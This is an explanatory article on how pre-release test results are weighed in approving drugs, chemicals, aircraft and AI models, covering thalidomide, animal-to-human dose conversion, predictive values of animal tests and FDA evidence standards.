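# How pre-deployment test results are weighed in approving new technologies

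## What counts as a pre-release test and who decides on it

A pre-deployment test is any laboratory, animal, human or engineering test, or any evaluation of an AI model, done before a technology goes into general use. Governments and companies use these tests to decide whether to release a new drug, chemical, aircraft or AI system, and on what conditions. Test results alone seldom settle that decision. For example, if a toxicologist finds that rats tolerate a sedative for thirty days, someone must still judge what this implies for a woman who takes it through nine months of pregnancy, and someone else, often in a different organisation, must decide whether the drug can go on sale. A public regulator makes the final decision for medicines, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, but for many other products the maker decides.

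### Kinds of test

Drug testing follows the most settled order. According to the National Research Council's *Science, Medicine, and Animals* (2004), researchers start with cultured cells where they can, but these tests can miss how a drug acts in a living body. Prontosil, the first antibacterial drug, has no effect on bacteria in a dish, but in a living mouse the liver breaks it down into sulfanilamide, which kills bacteria. Animal tests therefore come next. Researchers use two species because a drug that rats tolerate may poison guinea pigs. They give the animals high doses for 30 or 90 days, and pathologists then examine the organs. Longer studies look for cancer, infertility and birth defects.

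Human trials then run in phases. In Phase I, a small number of healthy volunteers take the drug, mainly so that researchers can look for toxicity. Phase II tests the drug in patients with the disease, to find the right dose and look for some sign of benefit. Phase III enrols thousands of patients at many centres.

Engineers test differently, for example by loading a wing beyond what they expect in service, burning a sample of cladding, or flying a prototype at the limits of its permitted speed range. They usually know the forces involved, so they can calculate a safety margin and then check it.

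An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe several forms. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful or unintended behaviour. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal workings, and other testers let the model act inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Carpenter and Ezell liken red teaming to the stress tests that supervisors run on financial institutions. In both, testers look for problems they have already imagined. Supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, for example, but they did not try a severe enough fall in house prices.

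### From result to decision

A test result needs interpreting before anyone can act on it. Patients want to live longer or be less ill, but these outcomes take years to observe, so in some fields of medicine the FDA approves most new drugs on stand-ins such as tumour growth or blood-sugar control. Whoever accepts a stand-in takes the risk that it doesn't track those outcomes. A regulator can approve a product, reject it, ask for more data, or allow it with a warning on the label or for some patients only.

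Regulators monitor drugs after release because trials are small compared with the market. The antibiotic chloramphenicol, which the FDA approved in 1949, causes a fatal blood disease in as many as one patient in 20,000, according to the FDA's *Drug Therapeutics & Regulation in the U.S.* A trial of 3,000 patients would have had about an 86% chance of including no cases. Once a drug is in use, regulators collect reports of adverse events and often require the company to run further studies. For the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do such studies five years later, according to a 2014 study by Moore and Furberg that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

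### Approval regulation and its alternatives

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Mandatory testing without this veto only produces information, while a veto without mandatory testing is an ordinary barrier to entry, such as a city's limit on the number of taxis.

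Several arrangements resemble a requirement for government approval but are weaker. Under notification, a firm tells the authorities what it plans to release and may go ahead unless they object. Under self-certification, the firm declares that its product meets a standard, as American carmakers do. Testing can also be wholly voluntary. A government may also require firms to disclose test results without having the power to block a release. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain powerful AI models to report test results but did not make them wait for permission.

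Even when the regulator never uses its veto, the veto leads firms to run more tests and keep closer to the methods the regulator prefers, because the regulator normally demands stronger evidence than a firm would demand of itself. Most of the system's cost comes from these experiments rather than from the decision. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who will judge its next application. Carpenter and Ezell do not claim that this arrangement is efficient, and whether it would suit AI is a separate question.

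The table shows what counts as a pre-release test, and who decides on it, for four technologies in the United States. The last row covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

| | Who runs the tests | Who sees the results | Who must prove what | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The company, through the physicians it recruits | The company and the FDA, while trials are still running | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use | The FDA |
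| Industrial chemicals | The company, if it tests at all; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order tests | The company and the EPA | The company hands over the data it has; the EPA must determine whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk | The EPA |
| Aircraft | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which leaves part of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff | The manufacturer must show that the design meets published airworthiness standards | The FAA |
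| Frontier AI models | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The developer, the evaluators it admits, and the public so far as the developer publishes | The developer has no general duty to prove safety to a federal regulator before release | The developer |

What happens when a regulator does nothing matters as much as who is named in the last column. Until 2016, an American company that had notified the EPA of a new chemical could start making it after 90 days if the agency did nothing. Congress then required the EPA to reach a finding first. It had made the same change to drug law half a century earlier.

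### Two ways of being wrong

Whoever decides can make a false approval, which releases a product whose harms outweigh its benefits, or a false rejection, which refuses or delays a product whose benefits outweigh its harms. The victims of a false approval can often be found and counted, but a patient who dies because a drug was delayed looks like any other patient who died of the disease.

How often each mistake happens depends partly on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful products it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless products it passes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 products come up for review and 50 are harmful. A test with a sensitivity of 80% flags 40 of the harmful products and misses 10. If its specificity is 90%, it passes 855 of the 950 harmless products and flags the other 95. If we treat every harmless product as worth having, a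 regulator who rejects only the products the test flags will make 10 false approvals and 95 false rejections.

The regulator, though, starts from the test result and wants to know what it means for the product on the desk. The positive predictive value answers this for a warning: it is the probability that a flagged product really is harmful. Here the test flagged 135 products and 40 of them are harmful, so the value is about 30%. The negative predictive value does the same for a clean result. Of the 865 products that passed, 855 are harmless, or about 99%. In general:

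positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

where the base rate is the share of harmful products among all those tested. If half of the 1,000 products were harmful, the same test would give a positive predictive value of 89% and a negative one of 82%. Nothing about the test has changed, but a warning now deserves far more belief and a clean result rather less.

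A regulator can reduce either false alarms or missed harms by moving the threshold at which a result counts as a warning, but the other will increase. Reducing both takes a better test or more data. Sensitivity also depends on the harm being tested for, so a test that catches nearly all liver poisons may miss substances that cause birth defects.

### Who has to prove what: the Elixir and the 1938 Act

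When evidence is missing or ambiguous, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. American drug law first placed it on the government. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company submitted nothing before it sold a drug, and officials who wanted a product off the market had to show that its label was false and misleading (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). A 1912 amendment covered false claims of cure, but only if officials could also prove intent to defraud. Officials took the seller of Banbar, a horsetail weed extract for diabetes, to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury found for the seller.

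In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide in liquid form. Doctors had used the drug safely for some time as tablets and powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that sulfanilamide would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. After its laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and found them satisfactory, the company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Nobody tested it for toxicity, and no law required anyone to. A few simple animal experiments would have shown that it was lethal, as would a search of the medical journals, which had already reported that diethylene glycol damages the kidneys.

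More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, many of them children with sore throats. (Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, gives 105 deaths, and Meadows gives 107.) FDA inspectors recovered most of the 240 gallons, but they could legally seize it only on a technicality. The label was false because "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and the product contained no alcohol. The agency would have had no authority to seize it if the company had called it a "solution".

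The next year, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which for the first time required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, 60 days by the time of thalidomide, the application took effect automatically. A slow or distracted agency could therefore let a drug go on sale without deciding whether the company had shown it was safe.

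### Thalidomide

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in November 1957 and sold it as a completely harmless sedative. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA had cleared Merrell's cholesterol drug MER/29 that April, based on an application later found to contain falsified laboratory results. The agency assigned the thalidomide application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined in August. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, Kelsey recalls that her supervisors gave it to her, their newest reviewer, because a sleeping pill looked easy.

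Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found gaps in the application. The pharmacologist asked how much of the drug the test animals had absorbed. The clinical part consisted of reports from about thirty doctors, many of which struck Kelsey as more like testimonials than studies. On 10 November 1960, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. She did this repeatedly until Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962, so the FDA never formally rejected thalidomide.

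Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the limbs, after long use of thalidomide. She thought that if the drug could do that to an adult within months, it might also harm a fetus exposed for as long. She asked Merrell for evidence about pregnancy. The company had one study, of women late in pregnancy, and was unwilling to do another, though it offered to put a warning on the label. That September Merrell assembled its clinical investigators to make the case for the drug to the FDA. They stopped criticizing the agency when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

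On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide over a possible link with birth defects. Thousands of children in Europe had been born with missing or shortened limbs. Kelsey admits the news surprised her, as she had not foreseen limb defects. She had objected to the drug because "there was no evidence that it was safe", which would not have been grounds for objection under the 1906 law.

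Nobody gave thalidomide to a pregnant animal before it went on sale, according to *The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002), a chapter that openly defends animal research. Grünenthal's researchers gave mice single doses above 5,000 mg per kg of body weight without killing them, whereas 300 mg per kg of the barbiturate phenobarbitone killed half of a test group. They also dosed mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits for 30 days without apparent harm, but did not measure how much of the drug reached the blood or tissues. In a popular version of the story, thalidomide passed its animal tests, and the disaster shows how badly animals predict harm to people. Time magazine's *The Thalidomide Disaster*, written at the time, already mentioned "a sheaf of reports on years of animal testing".

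Both omissions mattered. Thalidomide dissolves poorly, and it seemed harmless largely because the body absorbed little of it. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor, raised this possibility in print in 1960 and later found that a finely ground form in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. The suppliers later argued that companies did not normally test drugs for effects on pregnancy in the 1950s. But when Frank Berger described the sedative meprobamate in 1954, he reported mating rats that had been eating the drug and examining their young. Somers gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits only after the drug was withdrawn, and by April 1962 he had published a report of newborn rabbits with shortened front legs.

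It is unclear whether testing thalidomide on pregnant animals would have revealed the birth defects in time. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes Kennedy and Edwards (2007), who argue that the necessary strain of rodent was not in common use and that human trials of the day were too small to reveal so rare an event. They have a point about rodents. Rats given thalidomide more often lose and reabsorb their fetuses than bear deformed young, and mothers tend to eat deformed pups, so someone repeating Berger's procedure might have seen small litters and no short limbs. A rat study that showed no deformities might even have satisfied Kelsey. Botting has "no doubt" that the tests British experts recommended after the disaster would have detected the harm. That is probably right, since these included tests on rabbits, but the experts already knew what they were looking for. The record supports only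 the narrower claim that the original animal tests of thalidomide could not have revealed birth defects, so their results are not evidence of whether animals would have predicted them.

Kelsey's delay did not protect everyone in the United States, because the FDA's veto covered sales but not drugs that a company gave away in what it called a trial. While the application was pending, Merrell gave the drug to more than 1,000 doctors, telling some of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant, and 17 affected infants. Kelsey also gives a total of 17 infants but says that in about half the cases the mother had obtained the drug abroad.

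The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed in October 1962, dealt with both weaknesses. A company now had to prove effectiveness as well as safety, with adequate and well-controlled studies. The FDA had 180 days to review an application, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, and the drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it. The amendments and the regulations that followed also moved the first check earlier, requiring a company to send the FDA its animal results and trial plans before giving a new drug to anyone. At the last minute, Senator Jacob Javits added a requirement for patients' consent. FDA staff had learned from questioning Merrell's doctors that many of the women who took thalidomide never knew it was experimental.

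## How animal results are converted into human risk

When researchers choose the first human dose of a new drug, usually only animals have taken it. The FDA's guidance document *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) sets out the usual method for healthy adult volunteers, but lets companies propose another. The method gives a maximum for the first dose. Investigators may start lower, and they then raise the dose in stages while watching for harm.

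### From the animal study to the first dose

The calculation starts from the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), which is the highest tested dose that doesn't significantly increase adverse effects compared with a control group. Suppose toxicologists give three groups of rats 10, 50 and 250 mg of a drug per kg of body weight each day, and only the rats on 250 mg show more liver damage than the controls. The NOAEL is 50 mg/kg, even if the rats could have tolerated 200. The figure depends on which doses the toxicologists chose and how many animals they used. If a harm affects one rat in twenty, there is about a 60% chance that no rat in a group of ten will show it.

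Toxicologists must also decide which effects count as adverse, and the FDA expects experts to disagree in many cases. Its rule of thumb is to count any effect that would be unacceptable in a healthy volunteer after the first dose. Poor absorption can also make a drug look safer than it is, and is largely why thalidomide looked harmless in mice. If animals stop absorbing more of a drug above a certain dose and no harm has appeared, the FDA wants the calculation to use the lowest dose at which absorption levels off, rather than the highest dose tested.

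The next step is to convert each NOAEL into a human equivalent dose. Small animals have more surface for their weight than large ones and generally clear drugs faster, so a rat can usually tolerate more per kg than a person can. In the 1960s Freireich and colleagues compared cancer drugs across species and found that toxic doses in animals and people corresponded well when expressed per square metre of body surface. The FDA therefore gives each species a standard factor, roughly its body weight in kg per square metre of surface. The factor is 3 for a mouse, 6 for a rat, 12 for most laboratory monkeys, 20 for a dog and 37 for an adult human.

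human equivalent dose = animal NOAEL × (animal factor / human factor)

Here is the calculation for the rats above, alongside dogs with a NOAEL of 20 mg/kg:

| | NOAEL | Calculation | Human equivalent dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 50 mg/kg | 50 × 6/37 | 8.1 mg/kg |
| Dog | 20 mg/kg | 20 × 20/37 | 10.8 mg/kg |

The dogs tolerated less of the drug per kg, but after conversion the rat is the more sensitive species. By default the developer uses the most sensitive species, because it gives the most cautious starting dose. A developer with evidence that another species is more relevant can use that one instead. One family of antisense drugs, which are short synthetic strands that block a gene's message, causes the same immune reaction in monkeys as in people, but not in rodents, so developers normally base the starting dose on the monkey.

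Finally, the developer divides this dose by a safety factor, normally 10. In the example this gives 0.81 mg/kg, or about 49 mg for an adult weighing 60 kg. The factor allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, for differences in how species absorb and break down the drug, and for harms that animals cannot report, such as headaches. The FDA calls 10 a "historically accepted value" and leaves changes to it largely to judgement. It recommends a larger factor if harm rises steeply with dose, if animals died for no clear reason, if doctors could not detect the damage in a living volunteer, or if no earlier drug has acted on the same target. A smaller factor may be enough for a drug from a well-understood class whose toxic effects are reversible and easy to monitor.

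The conversion is a convention too. Surface area grows roughly with body weight to the power of 0.67, but a power of 0.75 fitted better in later analyses of the same cancer drugs. For a rat weighing 250 g, that would raise the starting dose in the example from 49 mg to about 76 mg. With no adjustment for size, the dogs would count as the more sensitive species, and the starting dose would be 120 mg. The FDA kept surface area because it produces lower doses, and acknowledged that no data showed the best way to convert a NOAEL.

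### TGN1412 and the minimal effect approach

In 2006, healthy volunteers at Northwick Park in London received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells. They developed a cytokine storm, an uncontrolled release of immune signaling proteins, and several of their organs failed. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* (Atkins, George and colleagues, 2020) reports that the animal studies had shown no reaction that severe. Investigators now stagger the first doses so that they can see one volunteer's reaction before giving the drug to the next.

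A safety factor offers little protection when a drug hardly acts on the animal's version of its target, because the animal will tolerate a great deal of the drug and the calculation will yield a high human dose. The FDA also applies no surface-area adjustment to very large proteins that go directly into the blood. With a tenfold safety factor, a monkey NOAEL of 20 mg/kg for such an antibody would permit a first human dose of 2 mg/kg.

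For drugs of this kind, developers have since turned to the minimal anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL. They estimate the smallest dose that should have any effect in a person from how human cells respond in a dish, how strongly the drug binds to its human target, and any useful results from animal studies. If human cells begin to respond at a concentration that corresponds to 0.02 mg/kg, the starting dose is around that level, a hundred times lower than in the calculation above. A year before the trial, the FDA had already suggested comparing the starting dose with the lowest dose that had the intended effect in animals. It said this might give an earlier sign of danger than the NOAEL for some drugs, including antibodies. But the comparison was optional and still relied mostly on effects in animals. Developers have no single agreed way to calculate a MABEL, and it is sometimes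 as high as the dose from the animal studies or higher, so it makes sense to calculate both and start from the lower.

### How often animals and people agree

Serious harm in first human trials is rare, and defenders of animal testing take this as evidence that the system works. Bailey and Balls (2019), in *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, reply that these trials typically involve 6 to 12 people, small doses and close monitoring. (Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal experiments.) They also point to exceptions, including TGN1412; fialuridine, a hepatitis drug that killed several patients in 1993; and BIA 10-2474, which killed a volunteer in a later trial. A low enough first dose can be safe even if the animal tests were a poor guide, so the rarity of disasters is weak evidence that animal tests reveal the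 harms people will suffer at full doses.

Concordance studies compare the harms that a set of drugs caused in animals with those they caused in people. In the best-known one, Olson and colleagues (2000) collected data on 150 compounds from 12 companies. The compounds had caused 221 toxic effects in people, and 71% of these had a corresponding effect in at least one animal species. Non-rodents alone, such as dogs and monkeys, matched 63% and rodents alone 43%, so adding rodents to non-rodent tests picked up only another 8 percentage points.

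Agreement varies widely around the average, depending on the organ. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) reports that agreement in Olson's study exceeded 80% for effects on the blood, gut and heart but fell below 35% for the skin. Tamaki and colleagues, who examined 142 drugs approved in Japan, found about 70% agreement for the blood but under 30% for the heart and circulation. The two studies' figures for the same organs probably differ this much because the studies included different drugs and counted matches differently.

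Regulators also need to know how often animal tests give false alarms, which Olson's study doesn't measure. It included only compounds that had already harmed people, so its 71% is a sensitivity, and a test that flagged every compound as toxic would have scored 100%. Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009) argue in *Are animal models predictive for humans?* that high sensitivity alone does not make a test predictive, and they want positive and negative predictive values of at least 0.95 before a test is called that. They give the example of troglitazone, which caused liver failure in fewer than 1% of the more than one million people who took it. That was enough to end sales, and animal studies failed to reproduce the effect. Their threshold suits a test that diagnoses a patient, but a company choosing which compounds to take into a small, closely monitored trial can make good use of a less predictive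 test.

Monticello and colleagues (2017) compared animal findings with Phase I results for 182 drugs for the IQ Consortium, a group of drug companies. They reported a sensitivity of 48%, a specificity of 84%, a positive predictive value of 43% and a negative predictive value of 86%. They concluded that these figures supported the current system of animal testing before human trials.

### What a clean result is worth

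A drug might have an 86% chance of being harmless after a clean animal study. How much the study added to that chance depends on how likely the drug was to be harmless beforehand.

Suppose 1,000 drugs are tested and 200 of them, or 20%, cause a particular harm in people. With the IQ Consortium's sensitivity and specificity, animal studies would flag 96 of the harmful drugs and miss 104. They would also flag 128 of the harmless drugs and clear the other 672. Of the 224 flagged drugs, 43% would be harmful, and of the 776 with a clean result, 87% would be harmless. These percentages match the published predictive values almost exactly, so harm must have been about this common in the Consortium's data. Because 80% of the drugs were harmless to begin with, a clean result raises the probability that a drug is harmless only from 80% to 87%.

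A likelihood ratio separates what the test adds from what was already known. It is the rate at which a given result occurs among harmful drugs, divided by the rate at which it occurs among harmless ones:

likelihood ratio of a warning = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.48 / 0.16 = 3

likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.52 / 0.84 = 0.62

The updated odds of harm are the prior odds multiplied by the result's likelihood ratio. A 20% chance of harm means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A warning raises the odds to 0.75, a 43% chance, and a clean result lowers them to about 0.15, a 13% chance. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. By a common convention, a test is diagnostic if a warning has a ratio above 10 or a clean result has a ratio below 0.1. A clean result with a ratio of 0.1 would lower the 20% chance to about 2%.

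Bailey and Balls centre their case on how weakly a clean animal result predicts safety in people. They note that in the IQ Consortium's own analysis, only two of 36 combinations of species and organ reached the threshold for a warning, and none reached it for a clean result. In their earlier work with a much larger set of drugs, they found that clean results were even weaker evidence. If a drug starts with a 70% chance of being non-toxic in people, a clean result in one of five common species raises this to 74% on average, and a clean result in monkeys raises it to 70.4%. (The IQ Consortium's figures would raise it to 79%.) Clean results matter most because companies move a drug into human trials on the strength of them.

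Even researchers who defend the tests have conceded part of this. Clark and Steger-Hartmann (2018) analysed more than 3,000 drugs and held that animal findings were predictive in general, but agreed that the absence of an adverse event in animals was not a good predictor of safety. Bailey and Balls go further and infer from this that animal tests are not fit for their purpose. But a warning with a ratio of 3 is useful to a company that has many candidate compounds and can accept losing some good ones. Bailey and Balls answer that warnings vary too much between drugs and types of harm to rely on, and that some of the drugs companies drop would have been safe and effective.

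Cancer drugs show how far predictive values can shift with the base rate. Atkins and colleagues obtained the animal results for 108 cancer drugs that had gone through Phase I trials, nearly all at one hospital in Houston. They sorted toxic effects into 13 categories, such as liver or skin, and counted a category as present if it appeared in at least one animal or one patient. Across the combinations of category and species, the median positive predictive value was 0.65 and the median negative predictive value was 0.50, so when animals showed no toxicity in a category, patients typically showed none only about half the time.

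This looks much worse than the IQ Consortium's 86%, but many toxic effects are very common in cancer trials, where 97% of the drugs upset the stomach or gut of at least one patient. When almost every drug causes an effect in patients, a drug that doesn't cause it in animals will usually still cause it in patients. When Atkins and colleagues counted only severe effects in patients, which are rarer, the median negative predictive values rose to between 0.71 and 0.81, depending on the species, and the positive ones fell to between 0.38 and 0.60. Their categories were also broad enough for a tremor in a rat to match a headache in a patient. Some effects seen in animals may not have appeared in patients because doctors knew of the danger from the animal studies and took steps to prevent it.

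### The compounds nobody tested in people

All of these studies leave out most compounds that did serious damage in animals, because companies usually abandon them and nobody learns what they would have done to people. Defenders of animal testing can argue that these missing cases are its greatest successes.

The direction of the error is partly predictable. Suppose animal tests have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 75%, and that 200 of 1,000 compounds would harm people. The tests flag 140 of the harmful compounds and 200 of the harmless ones. If companies then drop half of the flagged compounds in each group, human trials will include 130 harmful compounds, 70 of them flagged, so sensitivity will appear to be 54% and specificity 86%. The likelihood ratio of a clean result will appear to be 0.54 instead of 0.40, which makes a clean result look less informative than it is. The positive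 and negative predictive values stay the same, at 41% and 91%.

Bailey and Balls prefer likelihood ratios because these do not depend on how common harm is, but they do depend on which compounds companies drop. In the example, the predictive values are unaffected only because companies drop harmful and harmless compounds in equal proportion. In practice, companies drop the compounds with the worst animal results. If those would also have been the most likely to harm people, the published figures also understate how strongly a warning predicts harm. Nobody knows whether they would have been, so the missing compounds make the published figures uncertain but are not evidence that the tests work.

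Larger databases have not removed the difficulty. Liu and Fan, of the drug company Johnson & Johnson, combined records on 7,565 drugs and found 850 kinds of adverse event whose occurrence in animals was statistically linked to their occurrence in people. They included drugs still under investigation, which reduces the bias that comes from studying only approved drugs. But they could only estimate how often a harm was absent from both animals and people, because the databases contain only what researchers reported, and many researchers never looked for a given harm. Psychiatric disorders made up less than 1% of the adverse events in the animal records, compared with 5.4% of those in people who took conventional small-molecule drugs. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 121 publications and found that the reported rates at which animal results carried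 over to people ranged from 0 to 100%, with a high risk of bias in the underlying studies.

The argument resumed in 2026 with *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues). The paper reported that in every decade since the 1960s, between 80% and 91% of drugs entering human trials had failed, and that 77% of the failures had biological causes such as toxicity or lack of effect. It presented these figures as highlighting the limits of animal testing. In a letter to the journal, Groenen objected that a drug can fail on a biological measure for reasons that have nothing to do with animals, such as the company choosing the wrong target in the body or the wrong patients. He also raised the issue of the missing compounds.

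In *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) replied that they had never measured how well animals predict human outcomes and had not called animal models the main cause of failure. They accepted that the missing compounds limit conclusions about prediction, but added that their absence does not show that animal studies had picked out the right compounds to drop. Several of the responding authors belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments or to companies that work on alternatives.

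Groenen makes the stronger argument about what the failure rate means. Bailey and Balls had also cited a failure rate above 90% as a sign that something was "gravely wrong" with drug testing. But Filipova and colleagues, in their reply, cite a study of late-stage failures which found that 57% were due to lack of efficacy and only 17% to safety. Lack of efficacy points to problems with animal models of disease and the choice of drug targets, and is little evidence about whether toxicity studies in rats and dogs can detect a poison.

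### Replacing animal tests

Alternatives to animal testing, which researchers call new approach methodologies (NAMs), include tests on human cells, "organs-on-chips" that keep human tissue alive in small devices, and computer models. In December 2022 Congress ended the 1938 Act's requirement that companies test drugs on animals before human trials. In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal use and announced that it would phase out animal testing requirements, first for monoclonal antibodies and then for other drugs as data accumulated. Antibodies are a natural place to start because many bind so specifically to human proteins that the usual laboratory species hardly respond.

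By October 2026, the plan had done more to widen what companies may submit than to change what they must prove. A draft guidance from December 2025 would let developers of some antibodies shorten or skip long animal studies, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Animal Tests for Life-Saving Antibody Drugs* (2025). In March 2026 the agency issued another draft guidance, on validating NAMs. Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives* reports that officials said companies could submit NAM results even if the method had not been formally validated, and that animal testing would not disappear entirely.

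On 21 September, the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" throughout its regulations. The rule does not prohibit animal studies or change the standard of evidence, and the FDA will withdraw it if it receives significant objections. In July, the House passed the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the government a year to issue such a rule. The Senate passed its own version in December 2025, but both chambers must agree on one text before it can become law (Species Unite, *Ask Your Senators to Support the FDA Modernization Act 3.0*).

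Anyone using a replacement for an animal study still has to decide how far its result should change the estimate of human harm. Bailey and Balls cite work showing that tests without animals could have detected the dangers of TGN1412, fialuridine and BIA 10-2474. But the researchers who did this work already knew what had gone wrong, and detecting three drugs already known to be harmful does not show how many harmless drugs the same tests would wrongly flag as dangerous. Filipova and colleagues want new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet high standards for a defined use, and they point out that regulators never consistently held animal tests to such standards.

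Some harms also have no replacement test yet. Toxicologists look for effects on the nervous system partly by watching how animals move and behave after a dose. In BioSpace's *Addressing the Regulatory Reality of Replacing In Vivo Models in Drug Development*, an employee of WuXi AppTec, which sells animal testing, writes that no cell-based test can do this. He has a commercial interest in the point, but it is a serious one because Atkins and colleagues found that neurological and psychiatric effects were among the effects that even animal studies captured poorly.

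## How regulators set the bar for approval

Regulators use animal studies to help decide whether a company may test a drug in people. Before the company can sell the drug in the United States, the FDA must also conclude that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. No trial settles either question completely, so the agency has to decide how much doubt it will accept. If it accepts more doubt, it will approve more drugs that are ineffective or too risky, but reject fewer that should have been approved.

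### Substantial evidence and the two-trial convention

Since 1962, American law has required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), this means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. In a well-controlled trial, researchers usually compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo, another treatment or nothing. The comparison lets them separate the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation.

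The law refers to investigations in the plural, and for decades the FDA normally expected at least two successful trials. The reason is partly statistical. Researchers usually set a trial's one-sided error rate at 2.5%, which means that a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. If two trials are independent, the chance that a useless drug passes both is:

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

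This is not the probability that an approved drug is useless, which also depends on how many of the tested drugs work and on the trial's power, the chance that it detects a real effect. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of them work, and each trial has a power of 90%:

| | One trial required | Two trials required |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drugs approved | 90 | 81 |
| Effective drugs rejected | 10 | 19 |
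| Useless drugs approved | about 22 | fewer than 1 |
| Share of approved drugs that are useless | 20% | 0.7% |

Here the second trial prevents nearly all the false approvals, though it also keeps another nine effective drugs from being approved, and the extra trials take time and money. But if half of the 1,000 drugs worked, only 2.7% of those approved after a single trial would be useless, and a second trial would help much less.

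The figure of 1 in 1,600 also depends on the company running exactly two trials that don't share a flaw. If a company runs five trials of a useless drug and needs any two to succeed, its chance of getting them rises to about 1 in 170. Regulators therefore need to see the failures as well. In its draft, the FDA warns that a trial which rules out any meaningful benefit could cast doubt on the drug's successful trials.

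### One trial as the default

In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and the agency did so often, especially for cancer drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed all the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that since 2017 drugs had most often been approved with one supporting study.

In February 2026, the FDA's leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial with confirmatory evidence would now be the default. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its center for biologics, which covers vaccines and gene therapies. They argued that the two-trial convention made sense when companies tested substances whose workings nobody understood. Today, researchers can often show that a drug reaches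 its target and changes the biology of the disease, which makes a fluke less likely. A pivotal trial, the kind on which approval rests, costs between $30 million and $150 million and can take years. They also pointed out that a second trial doesn't help if both use an outdated treatment as the comparison. With only one trial to examine, they said, reviewers could examine it more closely.

The FDA approved imatinib, a leukemia drug, in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. Deaths from the disease then fell so sharply that the drop shows up in national statistics. But imatinib is now known to have worked, and a second trial is most useful for drugs with modest benefits, which are harder to distinguish from chance. Many drugs for common chronic diseases have benefits of this size. AJMC, a medical news outlet, notes that the FDA's new single-trial default will mostly affect drugs for common diseases,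 because the agency already approved many drugs for cancer and rare diseases after one trial.

Critics also doubted that the FDA was being consistent. In BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, the consultant Steven Grossman contrasted the policy with recent rejections in which the agency had asked for more evidence. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

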